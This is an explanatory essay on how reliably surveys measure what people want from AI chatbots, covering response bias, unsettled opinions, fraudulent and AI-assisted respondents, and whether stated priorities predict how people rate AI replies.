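A simpler method is to give people what they ask for, which researchers can do for only some of them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants worked through ten tasks and said whether they would like to discuss each one with a chatbot. The researchers carried out one of these decisions for a randomly chosen 1% of participants, and anyone who got a conversation early had to do without one on the last task. Participants therefore had a reason to answer honestly, although any particular answer was very unlikely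 to be carried out.

### When there is no audience

List experiments hide people's answers from the researcher, but Blair and colleagues and Bursztyn and colleagues both conclude that this method can't remove bias that comes from people's image of themselves. For example, a man who thinks he can take criticism might count "AI should correct users who are wrong" among the statements he agrees with, because leaving it out would mean admitting to himself that he would rather not hear about his mistakes. Randomised response and the crosswise model have the same limitation.

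If identity expression were the only bias, a list experiment and a direct question would give the same inflated figure. Researchers who found no gap between the two could rule out a large bias from respondents worrying about other people's opinions, but would learn almost nothing about identity expression. This is a serious limitation, because a lot of overreporting of exercise continued in a private web survey.

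Bursztyn and colleagues suggest several methods that might reduce this kind of bias by making an unflattering answer easier to give. One is to ask about other people, which has the problems already described. Another is to put forgiving wording before the question, such as "People differ in how much they mind being corrected by a chatbot". This wording is easy to add, but the evidence for it is mixed. One study found that face-saving answer options made reports of voting slightly more accurate, while another found no consistent effect of forgiving wording across four sensitive subjects.

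Short stories called vignettes may be more promising for surveys about AI values, though there is little evidence on how well they work. Half the respondents could read about a chatbot that tells a user his business plan has a serious flaw, and the other half about one that praises the same plan. Everyone would then say how likely they would be to use that chatbot again. Because respondents see only one version, they are less likely to realise that the study is about flattery or to worry about how their answer makes them look. Comparing the two groups would show how much flattery changes people's willingness to use a chatbot, although some respondents would still recognise the flattery and mark the chatbot down on principle.

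## Do people have settled views for a survey to find?

Calling an answer biased assumes that the person has a true view that differs from it. A man who rates accuracy at 95 out of 100 is exaggerating only if his candid rating would be lower. But he may never have thought about how accurate a chatbot should be until a researcher asked him. If so, more privacy wouldn't make his answer more candid, because he has no other view to reveal. Political scientists and psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1960s, and their results suggest that some survey questions about AI deserve much more trust than others.

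### Answers that change at random

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side of a typical policy question two years later. If everyone had answered at random, 10 in 20 would have done so.

People might simply have changed their minds. But in that case their answers from 1956 should have predicted their answers in 1960 less well than those from 1958 did, and in fact they predicted them equally well. Converse therefore proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have opinions that never change and everyone else answers at random. If *s* is the share with fixed opinions, then

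share on the same side twice = *s* + (1 − *s*) / 2

because half of the random answers match by luck. When the share on the same side is 65%, *s* is 30%. The other 70% have no opinion, although half of them look consistent. On this model the figure would still be 65% after four years. If instead everyone had a 35% chance of switching sides in each two-year period, it would fall to about 55%.

The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Fewer than one in five Americans seemed to have a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

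Several critics blamed the questions instead, as Smith (1981) explains in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate. If a question is vague, someone with a firm opinion may understand it one way in 1956 and another in 1958. Converse replied that people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers to the standard questions about it, so the questions seemed to work for people who cared. Smith thought that many people had weak or confused opinions, somewhere between none and firm ones.

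Either explanation could apply to surveys about AI. Someone might have no view on how truthful a chatbot should be, or might have one but take "truthful" to mean following expert consensus in one survey and presenting every side in the next. Better questions would help only in the second case.

### Opinions on laws that nobody knows

Pollsters have tested whether people make up opinions by asking about things hardly anyone could have a view on. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about an imaginary Public Affairs Act, 33% took a side. Smith also describes a national survey by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which 26% to 31% gave opinions on two real but extremely obscure laws. In both studies, the share fell to around one in ten when the interviewer first let people say they had no opinion.

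Offering a "don't know" option affects answers to ordinary questions too. In an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 4.7% of respondents said they didn't know how liberal or conservative they were when the interviewer did not mention "don't know", compared with 22.4% when the interviewer did. A slider from 0 to 100 has no obvious position for people who don't know.

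Many of the answers about obscure laws were guesses based on the laws' names. For example, people who wanted lower inflation supported the Monetary Control Act, although it dealt with bank regulation. Someone who guesses this way would probably give the same answer a year later, so asking twice can expose random answers but will often miss these guesses. Verasight's question about AI and freedom of speech could easily produce similar guesses. A respondent may agree because she likes free speech, without having considered what it would mean to treat an AI system as a speaker.

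A British study, *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on policies that didn't exist. The link was stronger when they were asked about their interest first. If the same is true of surveys about AI, asking people how familiar they are with chatbots could encourage them to invent opinions in the questions that follow.

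### Preferences that depend on the method

Some psychologists go further and argue that people often work out a preference while they are answering. The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each one separately. These are the bets and prices from one male college student, whom Lichtenstein interviewed afterwards:

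| | Chance to win | Chance to lose | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 to win 1,600 points | 25 in 36 to lose 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 to win 400 points | 1 in 36 to lose 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered him the choice three times, and he took B every time, yet he always put a higher price on A. The researchers argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, which favours the bet with the big prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, so inexperience is unlikely to be the cause.

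The student wasn't answering at random, since each method gave a steady result. But the results contradicted each other, and it isn't obvious which one was wrong. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings of the options.

A milder inconsistency appears when people judge AI. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of PRISM's participants returned in September 2025 and talked to four language models side by side. They rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and also ranked the four models. The model they rated highest came first in their ranking 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In nearly a third of cases, people's favourite depended on whether they were rating or ranking. Unlike the student's reversals, many of these mismatches could be near ties or slips.

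### Why the general mood is easier to measure

The public's overall mood about AI stays fairly consistent when the question changes. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the research website Our World in Data, compared five recent American surveys based on random samples and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. In an Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

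The gap ranged from nearly six to one in Pew's survey to less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Roser points out that fewer people report a positive view when they can choose a middle answer. The surveys also took place at different times between March and October 2026, and some used different methods, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the wording contributed.

The middle answer is hard to interpret. In the 1956 election survey that Smith describes, about 60% of those who took neither side on an issue said they had no opinion, while 34% said they weren't sure or that it depended. Pew's 37% could likewise include both people who have weighed the benefits against the dangers and people who have hardly thought about either.

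Surveys can show which way the public leans more reliably than they can rank values. Even in Quinnipiac's poll, the two sides were 21 points apart, so a wording change that moved a few per cent of people would not reverse the result. Random answers also do little harm, because they add about equally to both sides. A ranking of values depends on much smaller gaps. PRISM's participants rated helpfulness only 0.9 points above factuality, and a slightly different description of either could have changed the order. A value's position also depends on which others the researchers chose to list. The wide gaps in a ranking are more reliable, such as the one of more than 34 points between factuality and "reflects my values".

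A general mood may also be more settled than opinions on specifics. In Converse's data, party loyalty was far steadier than policy opinions, even though parties exist to carry out policies. People need less information to like or distrust something than to decide how it should work. Someone can be firmly wary of AI without having a view on whether a chatbot should put accuracy before kindness.

Even people with firm feelings about "AI" may have different things in mind. An Ipsos poll in 2025 found Americans almost evenly split on whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more concern than excitement. To find out why, the newsletter secondraven repeated one of the polls with 500 American adults for *What Do People Really Think About AI?* It then used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of, and found that they had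 been judging different things.

### Does the wording change answers about AI?

The best way to measure the effect of wording is to give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Few researchers have done this for AI, and the effects they found were mostly small. The Centre for the Governance of AI published one such experiment with 2,000 Americans in 2019. It asked some people whether "AI" should be carefully managed, and others the same question about "robots" or "AI and robots". Their average answers differed so little that chance could easily explain it. In April 2023 YouGov asked three groups whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% for the plain question, 61% when the introduction favoured a pause, and 60% when it presented both sides.

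Wording mattered far more in Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's experiment on self-driving cars. But there it changed whose view the question was about, while YouGov's respondents answered the same question whichever introduction they read.

None of these experiments tested for agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests AI models for the same bias, cites an estimate that the effect in people is about 10%. Researchers can detect it by reversing a statement for half the sample. Suppose 60% of people care more about accuracy than kindness, 40% care more about kindness, and a tenth of each group agrees with any statement. Then 64% of one half will agree that accuracy matters more, and 46% of the other half will agree that kindness does. The two figures add up to 110%, but without the bias they would add up to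 100%. Political scientists who reversed statements about conspiracy theories found that agreement bias could raise the estimated number of believers by half or more.

No published study appears to have done this for the values people want in AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports an American survey, included some reversed statements, for instance about supporting or opposing regulation that slows AI development. But the researchers didn't vary the wording systematically because they worried about the survey's length. PRISM's importance ratings used an agree-or-disagree slider, so they are open to the same bias. A habit of agreeing would tend to raise all the averages, so it could help explain why they are so high, but not why factuality scored so far above "reflects my values".

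Careless reading can have a similar effect, depending on the format. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, about 61% of respondents in seven countries passed a demanding attention check. When the analysis included only those 8,631 people, the preferences were slightly stronger, which suggests that the others had mostly added noise. These respondents were choosing between regulatory options, so a careless click could favor either one. On an agree-or-disagree scale, someone who keeps clicking near "agree" will push every result toward agreement.

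### Asking the same people two years later

PRISM-X also checked whether people's wishes for AI last. About 22 months after participants wrote instructions to an imaginary AI, Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written and asked whether it still represented their preferences. Of the 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it did, even though the group had become much more experienced with language models. The share who used them daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

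But approving of your own words is much easier than producing them again. People may not like to disown something they wrote, and agreement bias would push them the same way. The instructions were also often quite general. Many people would accept "be accurate and polite" as what they want even if a stranger had written it. Showing some participants another person's instructions would have revealed how much of the 92% came from this. If 80% had accepted the stranger's text, the result would be little evidence that individual preferences last.

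The participants could then edit their old text to reflect their current preferences, and 248 of them made changes. All but 42 participants had agreed that the text still represented them, so at least 206 of those who changed it had first agreed with it. Some only corrected spelling or grammar. Others added exceptions to a rule, dropped a rule or asked for stricter limits on harmful content.

Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, but a typical edit may have been equivalent to about half the text. People who made edits inserted, deleted or replaced an average of 121 characters, and the original PRISM texts averaged only 40 words, or roughly 240 characters. The size of the edits also varied a lot, with many small ones and some very large ones.

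The researchers used a language model to sort the instructions into 20 topics, and only one topic had become significantly more common. The share asking for guidance tailored to the user rose from 42.2% to 49.8%, an increase of about 40 people. This may be a real change, but the participants had just spent most of an hour on a study of personalised AI, repeatedly judging which model felt most personalised to them. Doing so could have prompted them to ask for personalisation. The other topics were more likely to stay the same because anything a person had written in 2023 remained in the text unless they deleted it.

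In a blind retest, participants would write new instructions without seeing their old ones. About 49% of PRISM's participants originally asked for truthfulness. If the new texts were unrelated to the old ones and 49% of all participants again asked for it, only about 49% of those who asked the first time would ask again. A much higher figure would show that individuals differ in lasting ways. A blind retest would tend to understate stability, though, because people may not mention everything they still want. Researchers could partly correct for this by showing participants both texts afterwards and asking about the differences.

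### Checks that most AI surveys leave out

Few studies of public opinion on AI are designed to test whether people have settled views. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI, with a median sample of 607 people. Thirty-eight of the papers did not report testing their questions beforehand, and almost none reported asking the same questions again later. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of good tracking studies among the field's main gaps. Some researchers may have tested their questions without saying so, and the review did not cover pollsters such as Pew and Gallup.

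They also ran a pilot survey in 2023, with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI. They recruited 50 people in each of six countries and kept 282 responses, after removing some that failed attention checks or looked copied or AI-generated. One question asked for a "story" about AI, and while preparing the survey they learned that in Japan this could mean either a factual account or a rumour. The survey was only in English, but some people answered in other languages.

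Tahaei and colleagues conclude that asking everyone the same questions, even carefully translated, risks misreading answers from other cultures. They didn't measure how wrong any published result was, so their critique is more a reason for caution than evidence of a particular error. It matters most for questions that use abstract words such as "fair" and "respectful", because the meaning of those words may vary more between cultures than the meaning of a question about whether someone used ChatGPT last week.

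### Which questions are likely to meet real opinions?

According to Smith's review, people give steadier answers when questions are concrete and close to everyday life, and when the subject matters to them. By this standard, people who use chatbots probably have real opinions about made-up facts, irritating flattery and refusals of harmless requests, because they have experienced them. The PRISM participants who asked for truthfulness did so unprompted, which is similar to the sign of real concern that Converse looked for. Questions about a familiar group, such as whether chatbots should treat children differently, should also get fairly steady answers. Real opinions about chatbot behavior are probably more common now than when PRISM began, since far more people use AI regularly.

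People are more likely to make up an answer about something they have never had to consider. Few will have a view on whether an AI should follow its developer's instructions when they conflict with the user's, or on how many harmless requests it should refuse to prevent one harmful answer. A survey can still record their first reactions, but a different example or question order might well change them. This is one reason some researchers have people study and discuss an issue before they answer.

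Who has a real opinion will also vary from question to question. A novelist may have thought hard about AI and fiction but never about medical advice. Researchers could look for people with real opinions by starting with an open question, as PRISM did, and noting who brings up a subject unprompted. They could then ask everyone the same specific question about it twice, some months apart. If the 162 people who mentioned guardrails in PRISM gave much steadier answers about refusals than everyone else, the question was probably clear enough, and many of the others probably had no settled view.

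## Are the people answering who they are supposed to be?

Besides collecting exaggerated opinions or ones made up on the spot, surveys can go wrong because the sample doesn't resemble the public or because some respondents lie about who they are. These errors are hard to tell apart from biased answers. If a poll finds many more churchgoers than the churches count, people may be exaggerating, churchgoers may be more willing to take part, or some respondents may be inventing answers for money. Invented answers spoiled a well-known British poll in 2024, and many surveys of AI values use the same kind of sample.

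### Samples and weights

For a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from a population in which everyone has a known chance of being picked. Pew, for example, mails letters to randomly chosen American home addresses. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers, usually paid, who answer online surveys. Many join through advertisements or email lists.

Opt-in polls are cheaper and aren't always worse. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of methods, explains in the center's *Q&A* on threats to polling that both kinds of poll may give similar results on what all adults think of something, such as the president. Opt-in polls do worse on young adults and rare behaviour.

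Neither kind of sample matches the population exactly, partly because many of the people whom researchers select at random don't reply. Pollsters therefore use weighting, which makes some respondents count for more than others:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

If people under 30 are 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, weighting counts each of them twice and each older person about 0.89 times. This works well if the young people in the sample have similar opinions to young people in general. But if young people who join paid panels use chatbots far more than others their age, the weighted sample will have the right share of young people but still too many heavy chatbot users.

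Weighting can't remove false respondents, and it sometimes gives them more influence. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 say they are under 30, and 20 of them are lying about who they are. Nine of the other 900 are also lying, so false respondents make up 2.9% of the sample. If weighting doubles the under-30 group's share from 10% to 20%, false respondents' share rises to 4.8%.

### The "Quiet Revival"

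In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on YouGov polls of 19,101 adults in England and Wales in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024. The share who said they went to church at least monthly had risen from 8% to 12%, and among people aged 18 to 24 from 4% to 16%. Newspapers reported that young people were returning to Christianity.

YouGov's respondents came from an opt-in panel, not a random sample. A random sample as large as the one in 2024 would have had a margin of error of only about half a percentage point, but the margin of error measures only the effect of chance in who is selected. In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared opt-in polls with surveys based on random samples, including the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people from a list of postal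 addresses.

| At least monthly churchgoing | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, all adults, England and Wales | 8% | 12% |
| YouGov, aged 18 to 24 | 4% | 16% |
| British Social Attitudes, all adults, Great Britain | 12% | 9% |
| British Social Attitudes, aged 18 to 34 | 8% | 6% |

The churches' records didn't fit the poll either. Humanists UK's *Gen Z churchgoing is actually still declining* (2026) points out that attendance at Church of England and Catholic services had risen since the pandemic, but was still below the level it would have reached if the pre-pandemic decline had continued. Humanists UK was campaigning against the report, though the figures come from the churches. The Bible Society stood by its findings, and a spokesman told Christian Today, "There's no reason to think that 'opt-in' surveys are inherently unreliable."

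YouGov withdrew the data in March 2026, after re-analysing the 2024 responses with newer tools and finding enough fraudulent respondents to change the main result by a few points. It had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly. The survey also set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity to represent young people from each ethnic group, which made the problem worse. Panels have few genuine members in such groups, so people who join to make money often claim to belong to them, expecting more invitations and rewards.

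If monthly churchgoing had stayed at 8% and 70% of the false respondents claimed to go, they would have needed to make up only about 6.5% of the sample to produce a figure of 12%. At the same rate, they would have needed to make up about 18% of 18-to-24-year-olds to raise that group's figure from 4% to 16%. YouGov's statement doesn't give the actual shares of false respondents.

The Bible Society had delayed publication for three months to check the data. Its researchers asked about weighting, sampling error and question wording, but as a client, the charity had no access to YouGov's fraud detection, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* (2026). David Voas, a social scientist who had criticised the report, said experts had been warning the charity for most of a year about bogus respondents, repeat respondents and people overseas who wanted the rewards.

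The random-sample figures are also hard to compare across years, because British Social Attitudes interviewers visited people at home in 2018, while most respondents in 2024 answered online. People tend to report higher attendance to an interviewer, so part of the fall from 12% to 9% may come from the change of method. The difference in method may also explain why YouGov's online poll found fewer churchgoers in 2018. But the change can't be hiding a revival among young people after 2020, because the method has stayed the same since then. *No revival in sight*, by NatCen, which runs the survey, reports that weekly attendance at Christian services among people under 35 was 3% in 2021 and 4% in 2025, and was never above 5% in between.

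The Bible Society still believes, based on other evidence, that a revival is under way. It planned to have YouGov repeat the poll with about 13,000 people in spring 2026, and to commission probability surveys from other companies. It hoped to report in the autumn, but no result appears to have come out by early December.

A better first step in explaining a gap like the one between the poll and the churches' records is to put the same question, in the same format, to a probability sample. If the high figure persists, people may well be exaggerating. If it disappears, the sample is the more likely cause. Before the withdrawal, a researcher who knew the work on religious attendance might have suspected exaggeration, since churchgoing could have become fashionable among young people, and tried a list experiment or a more private questionnaire to get more honest answers. Neither would have helped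 with respondents who weren't young British adults at all.

### How a few false answers create a rare opinion

False respondents do most damage when hardly anyone really holds the view in question. Many of them lean towards "yes" or "approve", as Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) describes. If *f* is the share of false respondents and they say yes 80% of the time, then

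reported support = (1 − *f*) × true support + *f* × 80%

| True support | Reported, if 5% are false | Reported, if 20% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.9% | 18.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

If 5% of respondents are false, measured support for the popular view hardly changes, but support for the rare view more than doubles. If 20% of the supposed young people are false, a view that 3% of real young people hold will appear to have nearly 20% support.

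In an American opt-in poll in December 2023, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center asked a probability sample the same question a month later and found 3%, as reported in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents under 30 told Pew they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested ways to remove bogus respondents from an opt-in sample of 11,114 Americans. The survey included four trap questions, including whether respondents used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist, and whether they had visited the International Space Station. Ten percent said they had visited the station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions. People who claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic were especially likely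 to fail, though many of them probably belonged to neither group.

Mercer measured how much more often people chose an answer when it came first in the list, which shouldn't matter to anyone reading carefully. Removing everyone who failed reduced the average effect from seven percentage points to three. A commercial screening service did about as well, but it would have rejected nearly half the sample. Matching people to voter records made the effect larger, mainly because it removed honest people who didn't want to give their name and address.

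Screening also showed that a sample free of fraud may still differ from the public. The survey took place just after the 2024 presidential election, which Donald Trump won by about two points. The unscreened sample showed a tie. After Mercer removed those who failed the trap questions, Kamala Harris led by three points, even with weights for age, gender, education, race and region. False respondents had tended to say they voted for the winner, which hid how far the genuine panel members leaned towards Harris.

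### Are language models answering the surveys?

Language models could make survey fraud much cheaper. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could complete surveys and pass for a human respondent. Kennedy calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each finishing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could in theory make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel using AI would make about $22 a month, because Pew allows one account per person and sends fewer than two surveys in that time.

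Westwood showed what an agent can do, which doesn't establish how many are already doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others overstate the danger and confuse several risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the critics works for Prolific, the site that supplied PRISM's participants, and another used to advise it.

Detection results from 2026 suggest that fully automated respondents are still uncommon on Prolific. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that recruited there, cites a test with 240 runs of AI agents and reports that 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of the agents. If every genuine person passed and agents on Prolific passed at the same rate as those in the test, agents would make up about 2.4% of respondents. Better agents would pass more often, so this estimate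 could soon be too low. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (September 2026) raises a similar concern.

People who get a chatbot to help with their answers are a more immediate concern. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 people in total. Signs of AI assistance appeared in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. They found no AI agents operating a browser. Measures to discourage AI use reduced it but didn't necessarily improve the data. Sehgal and colleagues found that even on Prolific, where AI-assisted submissions are rare, researchers routinely approved them.

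People commit plenty of survey fraud without AI. The psychologist Leib Litman found networks of people who trade advice on getting into surveys, as well as Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale. He told the Association for Psychological Science that respondents who look like bots are often people in other countries who speak little English and want the money.

Respondents who use AI to write their answers are a particular problem in surveys about AI. A chatbot asked to write instructions for an ideal chatbot will probably list accuracy, politeness and safety, because its developers trained it to value them. A company could then mistake its own earlier choices for the public's wishes. Truthfulness would probably still be the most common request in PRISM's free-text answers if chatbot-written texts were excluded. If chatbots had written a tenth of the texts and nine in ten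 of those asked for truthfulness, the share among texts written by people would be about 44% instead of 49%, still far above any other value.

### Who answers surveys about AI values?

PRISM's participants seem to have been real people, since they held long conversations with language models, but they weren't representative of the world's population. They all spoke English and took part in paid online research, and most had already used a language model. Prolific samples can differ from the public in other ways too. The one in *Generative Gap Filling* was more educated and more liberal than the American population.

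Such differences matter if people who differ in these ways also want different things from AI. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's surveys, for instance, heavier users of AI were more supportive of having it encourage positive social values. By their estimate, a sample that averaged two points higher than the public on their seven-point scale of AI use would rate that item about 0.4 points too high, equivalent to seven points on PRISM's 100-point scale. Researchers could weight for AI use if they knew how much the public uses it, preferably from a probability sample. But if a survey excluded everyone who doesn't speak English, weighting can't add their views.

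A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 people, but all were its own users, so people who avoid AI altogether had no chance to take part.

Careless or false respondents are most likely to distort results about unusual wishes, especially among the young. If an opt-in poll found that a fifth of adults under 30 wanted a romantic relationship with a chatbot, it would have both features that made the Holocaust poll go wrong. YouGov found that 7% of Americans would let AI give instructions for making weapons. That share is small enough that a few careless or false respondents could account for much of it, though YouGov may have removed most of them.

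False respondents can also distort comparisons between countries. OpenAI's study had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, an average of about 53 per country. Five false respondents would be nearly a tenth of a sample that size, and people who sell survey answers may claim to live wherever researchers are short of participants. Fraud can also distort measured changes over time, because a panel may attract more of it, or get better at removing it, between surveys. A company that saw support for fewer restrictions double in two years should check whether the amount of fraud in the panel changed before revising its rules.

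Bogus answers are much less likely to explain large differences between popular values. If a tenth of PRISM's participants had rated everything at 100, the other participants' averages would be 87.4 for factuality and 49.1 for "reflects my values", a slightly wider gap than the published one. Bogus answers are even less likely to explain the American public's general wariness of AI, because the surveys that Roser compared used random samples.

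Developers could protect the weaker results fairly cheaply by adding a few of their questions to an existing probability survey. They could also include trap questions in their own surveys and publish the results with and without the respondents who fail them. Without these checks, an AI company that buys respondents from a panel is in much the same position as the Bible Society, which could examine the answers closely but had to trust YouGov about who gave them.

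## Do people's stated priorities predict which AI answers they rate highly?

Even when a survey reaches the right people and they answer candidly, their answers may be a poor guide to which AI responses they will like. In the most detailed test so far, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with the scores they gave 29,347 responses. People who gave a value high priority tended to prefer AI models that other participants considered strong on it. But they didn't give extra credit to responses whose wording seemed to reflect that value, and knowing their priorities barely helped predict which of two responses they would prefer.

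### Comparing replies to the same message

PRISM participants gave their importance ratings before their conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models replied to the same message, and the participant scored each reply from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared replies only within a conversation, so the results didn't depend on how generously each person scored or how hard their questions were. The best and worst replies in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, which left plenty of variation to explain.

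Software measured 12 features of each reply. Seven were rough stand-ins for the values in the survey. For example, the software counted cautious phrases such as "seek professional advice" as a sign of safety. The other five, including length, were features that the survey had not asked about. In simplified form, the researchers then fitted this equation:

score = conversation average + (*w* + *g* × priority) × feature

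Here *w* is the number of points people in general add for a feature, and *g* is how much more they add if they gave the matching value a high priority. "Priority" compares a person's own ratings with each other, so a general habit of agreeing with survey items can't by itself produce a link between priorities and ratings of AI answers. If a woman's seven ratings average 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and she gives factuality 95, her priority for factuality is 1.5. Someone who rates everything at 95 has no priorities in this sense, so the researchers left such people out of this test.

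### What earned a high score?

The table shows how many points went with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the reply | Value it stood in for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Absence of defects, such as unfinished sentences | Fluency | +1.58 |
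| Similarity to the user's description of themselves | Reflects my values | +0.83 |
| Phrases such as "some people argue" | Diversity of viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Cautious phrases | Safety | +0.05 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Refusals and reminders that the model is an AI | None | −2.14 |

The last two of the 12 features, positive wording and praise for the user, had almost no link to ratings. Length had the strongest link, although no survey item mentioned it. A developer who had only the survey would know that participants rated safety highly, but not that cautious phrases would add almost nothing to an answer's rating and an extra sentence or two would add several points.

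The data can't show whether people would prefer 800 words to 400, because the models were told to be brief and the median reply had only 57 words. At that length, a longer reply may have had room for a useful point that a shorter one left out. About 13% of the replies stopped mid-sentence because they had reached a length limit. The models also dated from 2023, and a few of their replies went on to invent the user's next message. Today's models make such mistakes much less often and can write at far greater length, so the effects of length and fluency on ratings could be quite different now.

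### Do people reward the values they rate highly?

If stated priorities guided people's scores, *g* should be clearly above zero. Its average over the seven values was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so chance could easily explain it. Chen and colleagues also shuffled the priorities among participants 1,000 times, and people's own priorities did not predict their scores reliably better than somebody else's. Helpfulness was a partial exception, because people who rated it higher added somewhat more points for replies that stuck closely to their message.

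People may not know what they care about, or the software may have measured the wrong things. It used cautious phrases as a stand-in for safety, and numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for factuality. But a reply about pruning roses can be safe without a warning, and a reply full of names and dates can be wrong. Participants had also rated how well their favourite reply performed on each value, and each stand-in had almost no relationship with the matching rating. People who want a safe chatbot have no reason to reward cautious phrases if they don't think those phrases make a reply safer.

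The researchers therefore tried profiling each model by averaging other participants' judgements of how safe, factual or creative its replies were. They built these profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so nobody's own opinion of a model could create the result. With this measure, *g* averaged 0.93 (standard error 0.23). For example, people who prioritised safety gave relatively higher scores to models that others considered safe, even though they never saw the others' judgements.

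Some models were better than others at nearly everything, so the researchers checked whether people with clear priorities were just rewarding good models. When they matched each priority with the wrong profile, such as safety with creativity, the average link was −0.06. When they removed each model's overall quality from its profiles, the link for correctly matched pairs shrank to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero. The link was weakest for "reflects my values", which makes sense because a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect mine.

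If people had no idea what they cared about, a better measure shouldn't have helped this much, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.93 suggests a measurement mismatch at least as much as poor self-knowledge. But the profiles may have worked better partly because they average many people's judgements, which removes random error. A third measure, which combined all 12 features according to how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave 0.42. Even 0.93 is small next to the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst replies.

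Nobody independently checked whether the replies were true. The study can therefore show that people who value factuality favour models that seem factual to others, but not that they favour models that get their facts right. Longer replies seemed more factual to participants, whatever their accuracy. Someone who sincerely cares about accuracy may also misjudge a reply and score it highly because she can't tell that the model invented a convincing date.

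### Do people know what sways them?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can explain their own choices. In an experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

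Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by thinking of a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would, and are right only when the plausible cause is also the real one. They admitted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics who cite the experiment have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. Even so, the length of an AI's answer could affect its rating much as position affected the shoppers' choices. A participant who says he chose an answer because it was informative may not realise that it seemed informative partly because it was longer.

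Other researchers asked experts how much weight they gave to different pieces of information, then estimated the weights from the experts' judgements. A stockbroker, for instance, might rate a series of shares and say how much she had relied on each company's growth potential. A 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that the experts had poor insight into how they weighed information. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that almost all the studies in the review had found at least some agreement between the stated and estimated weights. They suggested that the experts were remembering rules from their training rather than observing their own thinking.

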